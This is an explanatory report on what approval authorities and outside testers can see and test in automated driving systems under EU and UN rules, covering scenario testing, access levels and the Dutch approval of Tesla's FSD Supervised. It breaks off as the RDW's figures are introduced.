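# What regulators and outside testers can examine in automated driving systems

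## What is a driving stack, and what does access to one mean?

A driving stack is all the software that turns a car's sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. Manufacturers keep it secret, but regulators must still decide whether cars that run it may go on sale, and consumer organisations rate how well it works. How much these outsiders can find out depends partly on the law and partly on how engineers build the software, which has changed a lot in recent years.

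### Modular and end-to-end stacks

For more than two decades, most developers built the stack as a chain of separate programs, or modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data, and a localisation program matches the data against a map to work out where the car is. Perception finds and classifies the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. Planning computes a path for the car, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

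Each module passes on its result in a form people can read, such as a box drawn around a vehicle or a curve for its expected path. If the car brakes late for a lorry, an engineer can look up whether perception missed the lorry, prediction put it in the wrong lane or planning left too small a gap. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives this ability to pinpoint the faulty module as the main advantage of the design. But Guan, Liu and colleagues point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that information gets lost between modules, and that engineers may tune perception to score well on detecting objects, which is only loosely related to what the planner needs. Engineers also cannot write rules for every rare situation in traffic.

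In an end-to-end stack, one trained network performs most of these tasks. It takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration commands or a planned path. Developers train the whole network at once by measuring the error in its final output and adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, to reduce that error. They choose the adjustments using gradients, which measure how much the error would change if a given weight changed slightly. In the training process Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, the network first learns to imitate recorded human driving. Developers then refine it on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, by rewarding safe outcomes. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, was the first version in which a single network replaced the company's hand-written driving code from camera to actuator.

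Such training does not require the network to represent a lorry as a box with a speed. If the car brakes for the lorry, the network must contain information about it, but that information is probably spread across many unlabelled numbers. A person therefore finds fewer signals to read, and engineers struggle to trace an error to its origin.

The contrast is less sharp in practice, because many influential end-to-end designs keep structured intermediate results, as Guan and colleagues stress. UniAD, a research system, still detects and tracks objects and predicts their movement, but its developers organised all of these tasks around the final plan. A tester could read these intermediate results, though the plan may also depend on features of the scene that none of them contain.

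Accounts differ on how far the industry has moved toward end-to-end learning. Nebot and Berrio Perez see it becoming a dominant commercial strategy, while *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that classical modular stacks still dominate deployment and that mixed designs are emerging at companies such as Tesla and Wayve. Both accounts can be right if the first describes where the industry is heading and the second describes cars already on the road. Authorities will encounter both kinds of system for years.

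### Levels of automation and permission to sell

The usual vocabulary for how much a car does by itself comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of engineers. Its six levels divide the work between human and machine:

- **Level 0:** no sustained automation. Emergency braking belongs here, because it intervenes only for a moment.
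- **Level 1:** the system either steers or controls speed, and the driver does the rest.
- **Level 2:** the system does both while a human must supervise. In what follows, "driver assistance system" means this level.
- **Level 3:** the system performs the entire driving task, but a person must be ready to take over on request.
- **Level 4:** the system also brings the car to a safe state by itself if something goes wrong.
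- **Level 5:** as Level 4, without limits on where and when the system can drive.

A system at Levels 3 to 5 is an automated driving system (ADS). The level applies to the feature in use rather than the whole car, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 traffic-jam feature. The level describes what the feature is designed to do, so a driver who stops watching the road while using a Level 2 feature is still the driver, and a Level 4 label is not evidence that the car drives well.

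Most systems are limited to an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the manufacturer says they work. One example from SAE International is low-speed motorway traffic in fair weather with good lane markings. Because the manufacturer sets these limits, it also decides much of what a fair test can include. On a real road, it can be hard to tell whether a car has left its ODD. SAE does not necessarily count a brief change in conditions as leaving the ODD, such as when lane lines fade for a short stretch and the car continues by following the vehicle ahead.

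Countries control the sale of cars in two main ways. Under the first, type approval, an authority approves a design before sale, and the approval covers every vehicle of that design. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the manufacturer is responsible for all aspects of the approval and for making sure that the cars it builds match the approved type. The approval authority, a government body, issues, refuses or withdraws the certificate and designates technical services, the organisations that carry out tests and inspections.

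Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the rules, and the authority checks afterwards. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, does not certify vehicles. Federal law, as NHTSA (2020) summarises it, requires the manufacturer to certify compliance with the safety standards and forbids the sale of vehicles that fall short. Consumer assessors such as Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings of new cars in Europe, cannot stop a sale under either arrangement, so their influence comes through buyers.

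A UN forum approved the first global rules for ADS as a whole in June 2026, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned that the type-approval regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

### One cut-in, from a sentence to a test track

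Testers work with scenarios, which are parameterized descriptions of traffic situations. A common one is the cut-in, in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead of the car under test. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three levels of detail, and testers can describe a cut-in at all three.

A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car joins a two-lane motorway from an entry ramp in front of the tested car". Experts can discuss this description, but a simulator can't run it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges. The tested car might drive at 60 to 130 km/h and the joining car at 40 to 100 km/h, with a gap of 5 to 60 metres and a lane change that takes 2 to 6 seconds. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, such as 110 km/h, 80 km/h, 20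 metres and 3 seconds.

Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) express this mathematically in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*. If the parameters have ranges V₁ to Vₙ, the logical scenario covers the whole space V₁ × … × Vₙ, and a concrete scenario is a single point in it. A test case is a scenario plus a pass/fail criterion.

The space is continuous, so testers have to pick points. Ten values for each of the four parameters above make 10,000 concrete scenarios, and a dangerous combination may lie between the values tested. Testers often assume that a small change in the parameters makes only a small change in the outcome, so a pass at one point is evidence about nearby points. Neurohr and colleagues warn against relying on this assumption where perception uses machine learning, because a minor change in the input can change the classification.

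Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictive automated driving systems*, tested a cut-in on a test track in France. Their research car drove at 50 km/h and a dummy vehicle at 10 km/h. The closing speed of 40 km/h is the same as when a car doing 80 km/h joins motorway traffic doing 120 km/h. They set the severity of the cut-in by time to collision, which Euro NCAP defines as the time left before the tested car strikes the target if both keep their present speed. In simple cases, it is the gap divided by the closing speed.

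The team specified this time for the moment the dummy finished its lane change. In the milder version it was zero, so if neither vehicle changed speed, the dummy's rear bumper would just touch the front of the tested car. In the harder version it was minus 1.5 seconds. The tested car would by then have overrun the dummy's rear bumper by 16.67 metres, the distance covered in 1.5 seconds at 40 km/h, so it had 1.5 seconds less to react. In one configuration, the car could steer into a free adjoining lane. UTAC, which runs the track, reported that the research car was the only vehicle it had tested that avoided every collision by itself in the harder version.

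A result like this holds for a few points in the space, under easy conditions. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues note that the dummies move stiffly and predictably against an empty background, with only one other road user present at a time.

### What a tester can see and do

Engineers have long sorted tests by how much of the system the tester can see, and a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues popularised the same terms in the auditing of AI. For a cut-in they come to this:

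| Access | What the tester sees | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The car's behaviour: when it brakes or steers, and how close it comes to the other car | Set the speeds, the gap and the surroundings, and repeat the run |
| Grey-box | Also some internal signals, such as the moment of detection, the path predicted for the other car or the path planned in response | Trace a late reaction to one part of the stack and choose the next run accordingly |
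| White-box | The code, the model's weights and its gradients | Compute with the model, alter parts of it and search directly for inputs that change the outcome |
| Documentary | Designs, hazard analyses, internal test results and processes, but not the working model | Check whether the manufacturer considered cut-ins, over which ranges and with what results |

The French track tests show how much a few internal signals can add. The team ran the harder cut-in with two prediction programs. A conventional one, which used a standard formula for tracking moving objects, recognised the lane change after 1.2 seconds, while a trained network took 0.5 seconds. A person beside the track would have seen that one run was smoother, but would have needed the logs to attribute the 0.7-second difference to prediction.

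In another test, a dummy pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car, and the research car, driving at 40 km/h, stopped 3 centimetres short of it. An outside observer would see a pass with an alarmingly small margin. The logs show that the software commanded a full stop as soon as it detected the pedestrian, so the car braked late because the parked car had blocked its view.

Grey-box access requires intermediate outputs that a tester can read. The maker of a modular stack can hand over a list of detected objects, but the maker of a pure end-to-end stack may not have one. White-box access doesn't solve this problem, because seeing a network's weights doesn't make them easier to interpret. However, a tester can use gradients to calculate how slightly changing each pixel in the camera image would affect the planned braking, for all pixels at once. If engineers wrote the planning rules by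 hand, the tester can read the minimum gap in the code.

Access to documents is separate from access to the stack, since an authority can have extensive files without seeing any internal signals. The files can contain safety reasoning that track tests would not reveal. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, experts describe hazardous scenarios and rate how often they arise, how severe the harm could be and how well people could control the situation, as Menzel and colleagues explain. The manufacturer may gather this reasoning into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. An authority may also audit the safety management system, the manufacturer's processes for keeping a system safe from design to retirement. In each case, the reader has to trust that the documents match the software in the car.

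Three more things determine how useful this access is, and the first is timing. Before sale, an authority can still keep a bad design off the road, but developers keep retraining their models with data from customers' cars and releasing new versions, so last year's test may have covered software that is no longer in use. After sale, anyone can buy the car and test the version that customers have. After a crash, investigators want to know why a particular car failed, for example, to brake when another vehicle cut in, and they depend on what the car recorded.

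Who chooses the tests matters just as much. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues observe that manufacturers can tune a system to any test whose conditions they know beforehand, and that track tests make this especially easy because they repeat the same conditions so closely. Twenty cut-ins that the manufacturer chooses are therefore weaker evidence than twenty that the tester picks unannounced. It also matters who may read the results. If only the authority reads the logs, it can refuse approval based on them, but no independent engineer can check its judgement.

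### Difficult scenarios, adversarial scenarios and tampering

In a difficult cut-in, another car moves into the lane ahead and leaves a human or automated driver little time or room to react. No system can avoid every collision, so rule-makers need a way to measure this difficulty. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car within its lane on motorways. The 2021 text on Lexploria, a legal database, requires the system to avoid a collision in a cut-in only if, among other conditions, the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before a set reference point. UNECE, the UN commission behind the regulation, also attaches guidance on determining how difficult a test is. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) ran a series of cut-in tests with a model first developed to separate avoidable from unavoidable collisions, and found they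 could also use it to grade the avoidable ones by difficulty.

An adversarial scenario is a plausible situation that somebody has searched for because it makes the system under test fail. Neurohr and colleagues describe one method that scores each simulated run between 0 and 1 for how critical it was, then uses an optimisation program to shift the parameters towards higher scores. The search can find only what the parameters and the simulator include. If the colour of the joining car is not a parameter, the search will not find a failure that depends on colour. Finding a failure also doesn't show how often the situation occurs. To estimate that, testers would have to sample scenarios in the proportions found in real traffic.

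Such a scenario can look easy. A white trailer might cut in gently, with plenty of room, but the perception software fails to detect it against a bright sky. The same car may handle a very tight cut-in every time.

Tampering means that an attacker interferes with signs or sensors, for example by sticking patches on a speed sign so that the software misreads it, or by shining a laser into a lidar to create a false obstacle. In an adversarial scenario, the signs and sensors are as they should be, and every road user may be behaving normally. Protection against tampering is part of security engineering.

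## What may approval authorities see and test under the UN and EU rules?

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, is the forerunner of the current rules. The EU relies on it for cars that still need a driver ready to take over. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own rules for vehicles that need no driver during the automated trip. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. Driver assistance systems come under UN Regulation No. 171.

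Under the EU's scheme for fully automated vehicles, manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed requirements for self-parking cars so that the EU could lift the limit for them.

### What the manufacturer hands over and what it keeps

A manufacturer that applies for EU approval prepares its documents in three parts, and the authority has different access to each. The application is a summary that describes the ODD, the main components, the outline of the software, and how the manufacturer chose and ran its tests. It becomes part of the approval.

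The manufacturer also hands over a formal documentation package, which the authority must keep available for at least ten years after production ends. In it, the manufacturer lists every variable the system senses, with its working range and its effect on the car's behaviour. It also explains what each unit does, which signals link it to other units and what the car does when something fails. But the package is supposed to be brief, and for the software the manufacturer need only outline the architecture, name its design methods and tools, and show some evidence of how its developers arrived at the system's logic.

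These requirements suit a modular stack, where a diagram can show a perception unit passing a lorry's position to a planner. With an end-to-end network, the list of variables could include nothing between the camera images and the steering and braking commands, so the authority would learn little about how the network turns one into the other. If software continues to learn, the regulation requires the manufacturer to document how it processes the data. The regulation does not specifically require a description of the data used to train a finished network.

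The manufacturer keeps the most informative material, which is the confidential analysis behind its safety argument. It must keep this analysis "open for inspection", for example at its engineering premises, at the time of approval and afterwards. The material includes hazard analyses, which work from possible hazards to the design and from the design to possible hazards, and the plans, acceptance criteria and results of the manufacturer's own tests. An inspector who wanted to know how the system handles cut-ins could look up which speeds and gaps the manufacturer had tried and how the car had performed. The manufacturer does not have to supply a copy, so the inspector probably needs to know what to look for before the visit.

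The authority audits the safety management system separately. The manufacturer must show that it has working procedures for design, testing, tracking failures, releasing software and fixing problems in cars already on the road, and that it audits these procedures itself, for example every two years. If it passes, it receives a certificate that lasts up to three years. The authority can check at any time whether the manufacturer still meets the requirements, and must withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer leaves major failings uncorrected. The manufacturer can then lose the vehicle's approval as well. Since the 2026 amendment, the manufacturer must also make arrangements to ensure that any other organisation involved in developing, building or deploying the system meets the same standard. This could matter when a carmaker buys its driving system from a software company.

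### Spot checks and injected faults

The authority spot-checks the safety argument to establish that it is logical and understandable and that the manufacturer has implemented it in the car's functions. It does not have to review the whole argument. It also checks whether the manufacturer's test plans cover enough scenarios to demonstrate safety, and whether the manufacturer completed the planned tests.

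The manufacturer has to show that its system will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Excellent lane keeping therefore can't make up for handling cut-ins worse than people do. The manufacturer chooses the numerical target, but the European Commission suggests an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on EU crashes involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Ten million hours is more than 1,100 years of continuous driving, so authorities can't check such a figure on a track and can only judge whether the manufacturer's data and reasoning support it.

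The authority must also check what happens when a part of the system breaks. Testers simulate the effects of a fault inside a unit by sending signals to electrical or mechanical components. They might simulate a radar that has stopped sending data and see whether the car warns its occupants and stops safely. The result must match the manufacturer's hazard analysis. These tests require slightly more than black-box access, because the testers intervene inside the car and need to know which signals pass between its units.

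Injecting faults shows how the car responds when parts break, but it would not show that a camera network fails to detect a white trailer against a bright sky, because every part may be working as designed. To find such weaknesses, the authority has to check scenarios that are critical for detection and decision-making. The regulation's examples include an object that is difficult to detect, a car reaching the edge of its ODD and a lost data connection. The authority decides how many of these scenarios to run and how difficult to make them.

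### Who chooses the tests

The regulation lists minimum tests for lane keeping, lane changes, junctions, traffic rules, obstacles, cut-ins, parking and several other situations, where these fall within the ODD. The manufacturer declares the system's limits, and the authority then defines combinations of parameters, such as the car's speed, the target's position and the lane's curvature.

For cut-ins, the regulation also has a formula for when the car must avoid a collision. It is a condition on the time to collision at the moment when the other vehicle has moved 30 centimetres into the lane:

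time to collision > v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, β is the strongest braking the rule assumes (6 m/s² for an ordinary car), ρ is the 0.1 seconds the system needs to start braking and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes need to reach full force. The first term follows from mechanics. A car braking at β takes v/β seconds to lose a closing speed of v, and it closes the gap at an average speed of v/2 during that time. It therefore needs a gap that it would cover in v/2β seconds at the original closing speed.

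If a tested car is travelling at 110 km/h and another car joins ahead of it at 80 km/h, the closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s. The formula then gives a time-to-collision limit of 0.94 seconds, or a gap of about 7.9 metres. With a gap of 20 metres, the time to collision is 2.4 seconds, so the tested car has to avoid the crash. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the formula assumes much gentler braking, so the limit rises to 1.9 seconds, or nearly 16 metres. As in Regulation 157, the duty to avoid a crash depends on the joining car being visible for 0.72 seconds.

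Such a rule lets the authority choose any combination of the scenario's parameters and still know what counts as a pass. The tests must include cut-ins on both sides of the limit, with vehicles that brake, accelerate or hold their speed. The manufacturer must also satisfy the authority that the car would drive safely in untested conditions. But the regulation does not require the authority to keep its chosen speeds and gaps secret until the day of the test.

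The authority can also ask for scenarios that are not on the list, provided they lie within the ODD. The 2022 text provides only that testers "can" run these scenarios at the authority's request, whereas the 2026 rules for self-parking cars use "shall" and have the authority set the pass and fail criteria. The authority therefore has a stronger position on self-parking cars than on driverless shuttles in city traffic.

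The manufacturer has much influence over the test even in the car park. One set of trials uses the "smallest relevant object", which the European Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. Testers place it behind a bend, at the top and bottom of ramps and in a parking space, and check that the car stops. The manufacturer specifies the object. If it names one the size of a six-year-old, the prescribed trials will not show whether the car would stop for a crawling toddler. An authority that notices this gap could ask for a test with a toddler-sized object as an additional condition, or reject the manufacturer's choice as unsafe.

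### Who runs the tests

At the time of approval, the authority "shall conduct or shall witness at least" the listed tests. Read literally, this requires someone from the authority or its technical service to be present at each test, whoever runs it.

Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) read the passage differently in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. In their view, the passage concerns all the tests done for the approval, and therefore mainly those that the manufacturer carries out. The authority's job is to verify the manufacturer's evidence. It agrees to the choice of parameters, so that the tests are broad enough, and selects which tests to conduct or witness. It must hold some physical tests but decides how many.

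Other parts of the regulation give this reading some support. Under them, the authority verifies the safety argument through "targeted spot checks and tests" and tries out a number of functions that it selects. The reading is also practical. If a shuttle's ODD includes cities in five countries, the manufacturer must show that the shuttle obeys the traffic rules in all five, but Ciuffo and colleagues see no need for the authority to repeat the tests in each country. However, a free choice among the tests is hard to reconcile with the words "at least". The 2025 document is voluntary guidance, and the regulation prevails wherever the two conflict.

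The difference affects how much the public can learn from an approval. On the literal reading, an independent person has watched the car handle every relevant item on the list, while on the Joint Research Centre's reading, that person may have watched a sample and read the manufacturer's reports on the rest. The guidance also weakens the authority's control over the parameters. The authority defines them under the regulation, but Ciuffo and colleagues describe the authority as "agreeing on" them, which suggests that the manufacturer proposes the values and knows them in advance.

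### Simulation and the rules for trusting it

The manufacturer may use simulation as evidence, especially for situations that are hard to stage on a track or in traffic. But an authority cannot grant approval based on simulations alone, and simulations cannot replace the listed physical tests.

Before simulated results can count, the manufacturer must show that the simulator is credible by running the same scenario in simulation and in reality and comparing the outcomes. If the scenario involves another vehicle cutting in, the manufacturer might compare when the car starts to brake, how quickly it slows and how close it comes to the other vehicle. The manufacturer sets the tolerance for differences and must justify it.

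The manufacturer also has to find out which simulator settings affect the result most, for example by changing each slightly and running the model again. It then estimates how uncertain those settings are and calculates how much uncertainty they add to the result. If the simulator predicts that the car will stop 50 centimetres short of an obstacle, with an uncertainty of 80 centimetres, the manufacturer can't count this as a safe stop and has to leave a larger margin. The manufacturer records all this in a "simulation handbook", together with the simulator's assumptions and limitations, the origin of its data and the qualifications of the people who use it.

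The authority reads this handbook and may check the simulator with physical tests. Ciuffo and colleagues add that the authority must approve the simulation methods before the manufacturer uses them for verification tests. They do not assume that authorities will run simulations themselves.

A less clear passage of the regulation could give authorities more. It requires the manufacturer to deliver the handbook "together with the corresponding release" of the modelling and simulation software and the data it produced. Read literally, this would give the authority a working simulator. But the passage does not mention the manufacturer's driving software, without which a simulator of roads and traffic is of little use to a tester. It also does not expressly give the authority a right to run its own scenarios.

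### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two new regulations on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. They take the same approach to safety but have different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin incorporating some or all of such a regulation into its national rules, and must explain why in writing if it decides that it cannot.

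Regulation 185 is not yet in force, and no authority can grant an approval under it until it is. The objection period that the United Nations opened in July ends on 30 January 2027. Unless enough countries object to block it, the regulation will enter into force on the day it counts as adopted. It will not apply in countries that have objected or have given notice that they will not start applying it on that day.

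Under both regulations, the manufacturer must have a safety management system, test its ADS in simulation, on a track and in real traffic, set out its evidence in a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after sale. *ADS* (2026), from the vehicle rule-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises these requirements as they appear in the proposal for the global regulation. At a UN session in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the regulations rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026). The law firm Sidley also stresses in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the global regulation does not prescribe a single performance threshold.

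This flexibility is useful because one fixed set of tests would hardly suit both a city robotaxi and a motorway lorry, and manufacturers could tune their systems to it. But the value of a safety case depends on how well the assessor judges it, and two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same one. Under the 1958 agreement, a lenient judgement in one country can allow a system onto the roads of others.

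The authority's main independent check is confirmatory testing, in which an assessor verifies the manufacturer's results. While the official guidance was being drafted, the European Commission proposed that assessors choose scenarios based on the ODD, the system description and the claims in the safety case, and that they may use simulation, GlobalAutoRegs reports. SAE International proposed that an assessor who wants to see other scenarios should ask the manufacturer for further test evidence, under protocols that both sides agree on. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE's version of confirmatory testing is meant to verify that the manufacturer's testing was accurate. An assessor who kept to that purpose would mostly repeat the manufacturer's own tests.

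Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), covers tests that the car appears to have failed. The assessor would give the manufacturer the results, and the manufacturer would repeat the test. If the result is the same, the manufacturer would develop a remedy and provide evidence that it works. If the result is different, the assessor and manufacturer would discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next.

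This is sensible when a test dummy was in the wrong place or a sensor was dirty, but less convincing when a failure occurs only occasionally. If a car hits the dummy in one cut-in out of ten, it has a 73 per cent chance of passing three repeats in a row (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The manufacturer's results would differ from the assessor's even though the assessor had found a serious fault. An assessor should ask for many repeats, or for the logs of the failed run, before accepting that the first result was a fluke.

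The 13 November 2026 version of the guidance covers driving performance, safety management, test methods, safety cases and monitoring after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The responsible working party submitted it for discussion at the forum's session of 16 to 20 November. A vote can follow in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so Regulation 185 may be in force for several weeks before its guidance is final. Government and industry experts have also begun to meet in workshops to compare how they apply the rules. Work on further changes is under way, including on end-to-end systems. In September the working party also agreed amendments on safety management systems that bring the older Regulation 157 closer to the new regulations.

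### What authorities learn after sale

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer must notify the authorities and the European Commission without delay of any safety-critical event. These events include collisions with the ADS engaged in which someone needs medical help, an airbag deploys or the damage exceeds a set threshold. Within a month, the manufacturer must report certain problems that it needs to remedy, such as a car driving outside its ODD or failing to reach a safe stop. Every year it must send the approval authority a broader report, with events counted per hour or per kilometre, and show that the system is performing as well as the pre-sale assessment indicated.

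The authorities may ask for the data behind these reports. The manufacturer should also tell the approval authority if it has already processed the data, which matters because filtering can remove events. The authority sends the annual report to its counterparts in other EU countries and to the Commission. The regulation does not require anyone to publish it.

The cars store a log of important events, including when the ADS was switched on or off, when an emergency manoeuvre began and ended, and when the system failed. Each entry contains the time, the place, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason. The clock only has to be accurate to within a second, which is too coarse to reliably show a difference like the one between the two prediction programs in the French track tests. The log doesn't have to record which objects the car detected or what path it planned. A separate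 event data recorder stores information about the vehicle's movements in a crash, but investigators who want to know why the car braked late may still need the manufacturer's data.

The UN rules could give investigators more evidence. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes rules that include a data storage system for safety-relevant information and a duty to report critical and significant events. A June 2026 proposal for the global technical regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require recording images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. An investigator could at least see from these images whether the other vehicle was in plain view.

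If an authority approves a car on the basis of a sample of tests and a written argument, it relies on monitoring to catch the remaining faults. Those faults will come to light in traffic, among people who never agreed to take part in a trial, and a report that arrives within a month cannot help the first person who is hurt. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN regulations but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as the "definitive validation of this technology".

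The case for monitoring is that no amount of testing before sale will uncover every dangerous situation. Under the EU rules, a manufacturer that modifies its system because of a serious, newly discovered problem must describe the scenario that caused the problem, and later tests can then include that scenario. The limit of 1,500 vehicles, where it still applies, also restricts how much harm a bad system can do.

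With a small fleet, however, it takes a long time to learn from deaths alone how dangerous a system is. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would drive about 5.5 million hours in a year. At the Commission's indicative rate of one death per ten million hours, about 0.5 deaths would be expected. A system three times as dangerous would be expected to cause about 1.6, but there would still be a roughly one in five chance of a year with no deaths. Authorities therefore need warning signs that are much more common than deaths.

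Near misses are the natural candidate. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented a study in October 2026 of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American collection of data on everyday driving. The study tested how well simple measurements distinguish crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that the measurement will rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time.

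This is encouraging, but the drivers in SHRP2 were human. An ADS might keep a generous distance from every vehicle it detects and still hit one it fails to detect, with no near misses beforehand. Monitoring is likely to work better for risks that build up gradually, such as following too closely, than for sudden failures of perception.

### Source code, weights and adversarial search

Under Regulation 2022/1426, authorities can inspect safety analyses, test plans and results, but the regulation does not expressly entitle them to demand source code, a network's weights or a runnable copy of the driving software. An inspector might see code during a visit if the manufacturer used it to support an argument, but the regulation does not require the manufacturer to show it.

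The EU's general type-approval law, Regulation 2018/858, goes further. Article 25 gives approval authorities and technical services access to the vehicle software and algorithms they need for their work. "Software and algorithms" is broad enough to include source code and arguably a neural network's weights. An authority would therefore have a legal argument for examining either, but the rules specific to automated driving contain no procedure for doing so and no criteria for judging the results.

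Neither NHTSA's published list of the UN regulations' contents nor the GlobalAutoRegs summary mentions source code, weights or a runnable model. Both are short, so they are weak evidence about the details, but they make clear that the approval authority's work centres on the safety case, the management system, tests and reports.

The EU regulation does not require an adversarial search either. The manufacturer has to create critical scenarios, using expert knowledge and traffic data, and should include parameter values beyond those already observed. The authority checks that the scenarios provide enough coverage. But a manufacturer can cover the parameter space with an evenly spaced grid, without using the result of one run to look for a worse one. The regulation comes closest to requiring a search for failures in its rules on simulators. The manufacturer must explore the inputs widely enough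 to find combinations that make the simulator behave unrealistically, but has no equivalent duty to look for combinations that make the car crash.

An authority could try such a search itself, since it sets the parameters and can ask for additional scenarios within the ODD. If the car only just avoided a cut-in at 12 metres, the next run could be at 11 metres, or at 12 metres in low sun. Each run on a track takes time and the crew has to reset the dummy, so an authority could probably manage dozens of runs for one scenario. A computer search may need thousands, so the authority would need the driving software in a form it can run, or a manufacturer willing to run the scenarios for it.

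## What did the Dutch authority examine before approving Tesla's driver assistance?

On 10 April 2026, the RDW, the Dutch approval authority, approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD Supervised, for use in the Netherlands. It was the system's first approval in Europe. Despite the name, FSD Supervised is a driver assistance system. It can steer, brake, accelerate and change lanes in cities and on motorways, and the driver may take both hands off the wheel. But the driver remains responsible and must be able to take over immediately, as the RDW stressed when it announced the approval.

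The RDW examined the system for more than 18 months before approving it. Safety campaigners, journalists and other governments then tried to find out what it had seen and how it had reached its decision.

### What the two legal routes require

The RDW approved the system under UN Regulation No. 171, with an exemption for features that the regulation does not allow. The original version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), gives the authority much the same access to documents as the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. The authority receives a short set of documents and may inspect the manufacturer's confidential analyses, but the required documents do not include source code, model weights or a description of the training data.

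The manufacturer also declares what the system can do, such as the highest speed at which it can avoid a stationary car or a crossing pedestrian without the driver's help. The authority uses this declaration to set the parameters of the track tests, which it must carry out or witness. It must also observe the car in real traffic in at least one country, and check that the system detects when drivers stop paying attention.

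To count as having a capability, the system should succeed in at least 90 per cent of the corresponding tests. But a basic test requires only two successes, in two runs or in three if one of the first two fails. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing is p² + 2p²(1 − p), where the first term covers two successes in a row and the second covers one success and one failure, in either order, followed by a success. A system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of passing, but one that succeeds only 70 per cent of the time still has a 78 per cent chance. The authority therefore relies mostly on the manufacturer's documents for evidence of the 90 per cent rate, unless it uses its right to demand more runs.

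Driving tests alone can't show that a car meets every requirement. Where the regulation says "shall be designed to", the authority is expected to assess the design itself, including its control strategies. For example, a car must be designed to respond appropriately to traffic lights and stop signs when making a turn. The maker of a modular stack could show an inspector the rule that stops the car at a red light. But the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) describes FSD Supervised as an end-to-end system. Some of its exemptions exist because the current rules do not fully fit a system that operates as a single entity. If there is no written rule for red lights, an inspector has to judge from the car's behaviour or from the developer's account of how it trained the network.

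Other exemptions cover how the car drives. Existing rules allow hands-free driving only on motorways, and Tesla's system can also adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic when it is unsure of the speed limit. Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain the conflict, describe the effects on safety and the environment, and present test results proving that the technology is at least as safe as it would be under the waived rules. The article does not specify who must run the tests, how many to run or how to measure safety. It also gives the authority no additional access to the software.

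Such an approval is provisional and applies only in the country that grants it until the European Commission authorises it for the whole EU. If that happens, Article 40 requires the Commission to start adapting the rules. Traficom expects the adaptation to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the technology. The evidence for one company's product could therefore shape the rules for the whole industry.

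### The RDW's figures and Tesla's figures

The RDW published its fullest account in June, after questions in the Dutch parliament. The RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* gives several figures for the assessment. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* gives other figures without naming their source, though they probably come from Tesla.
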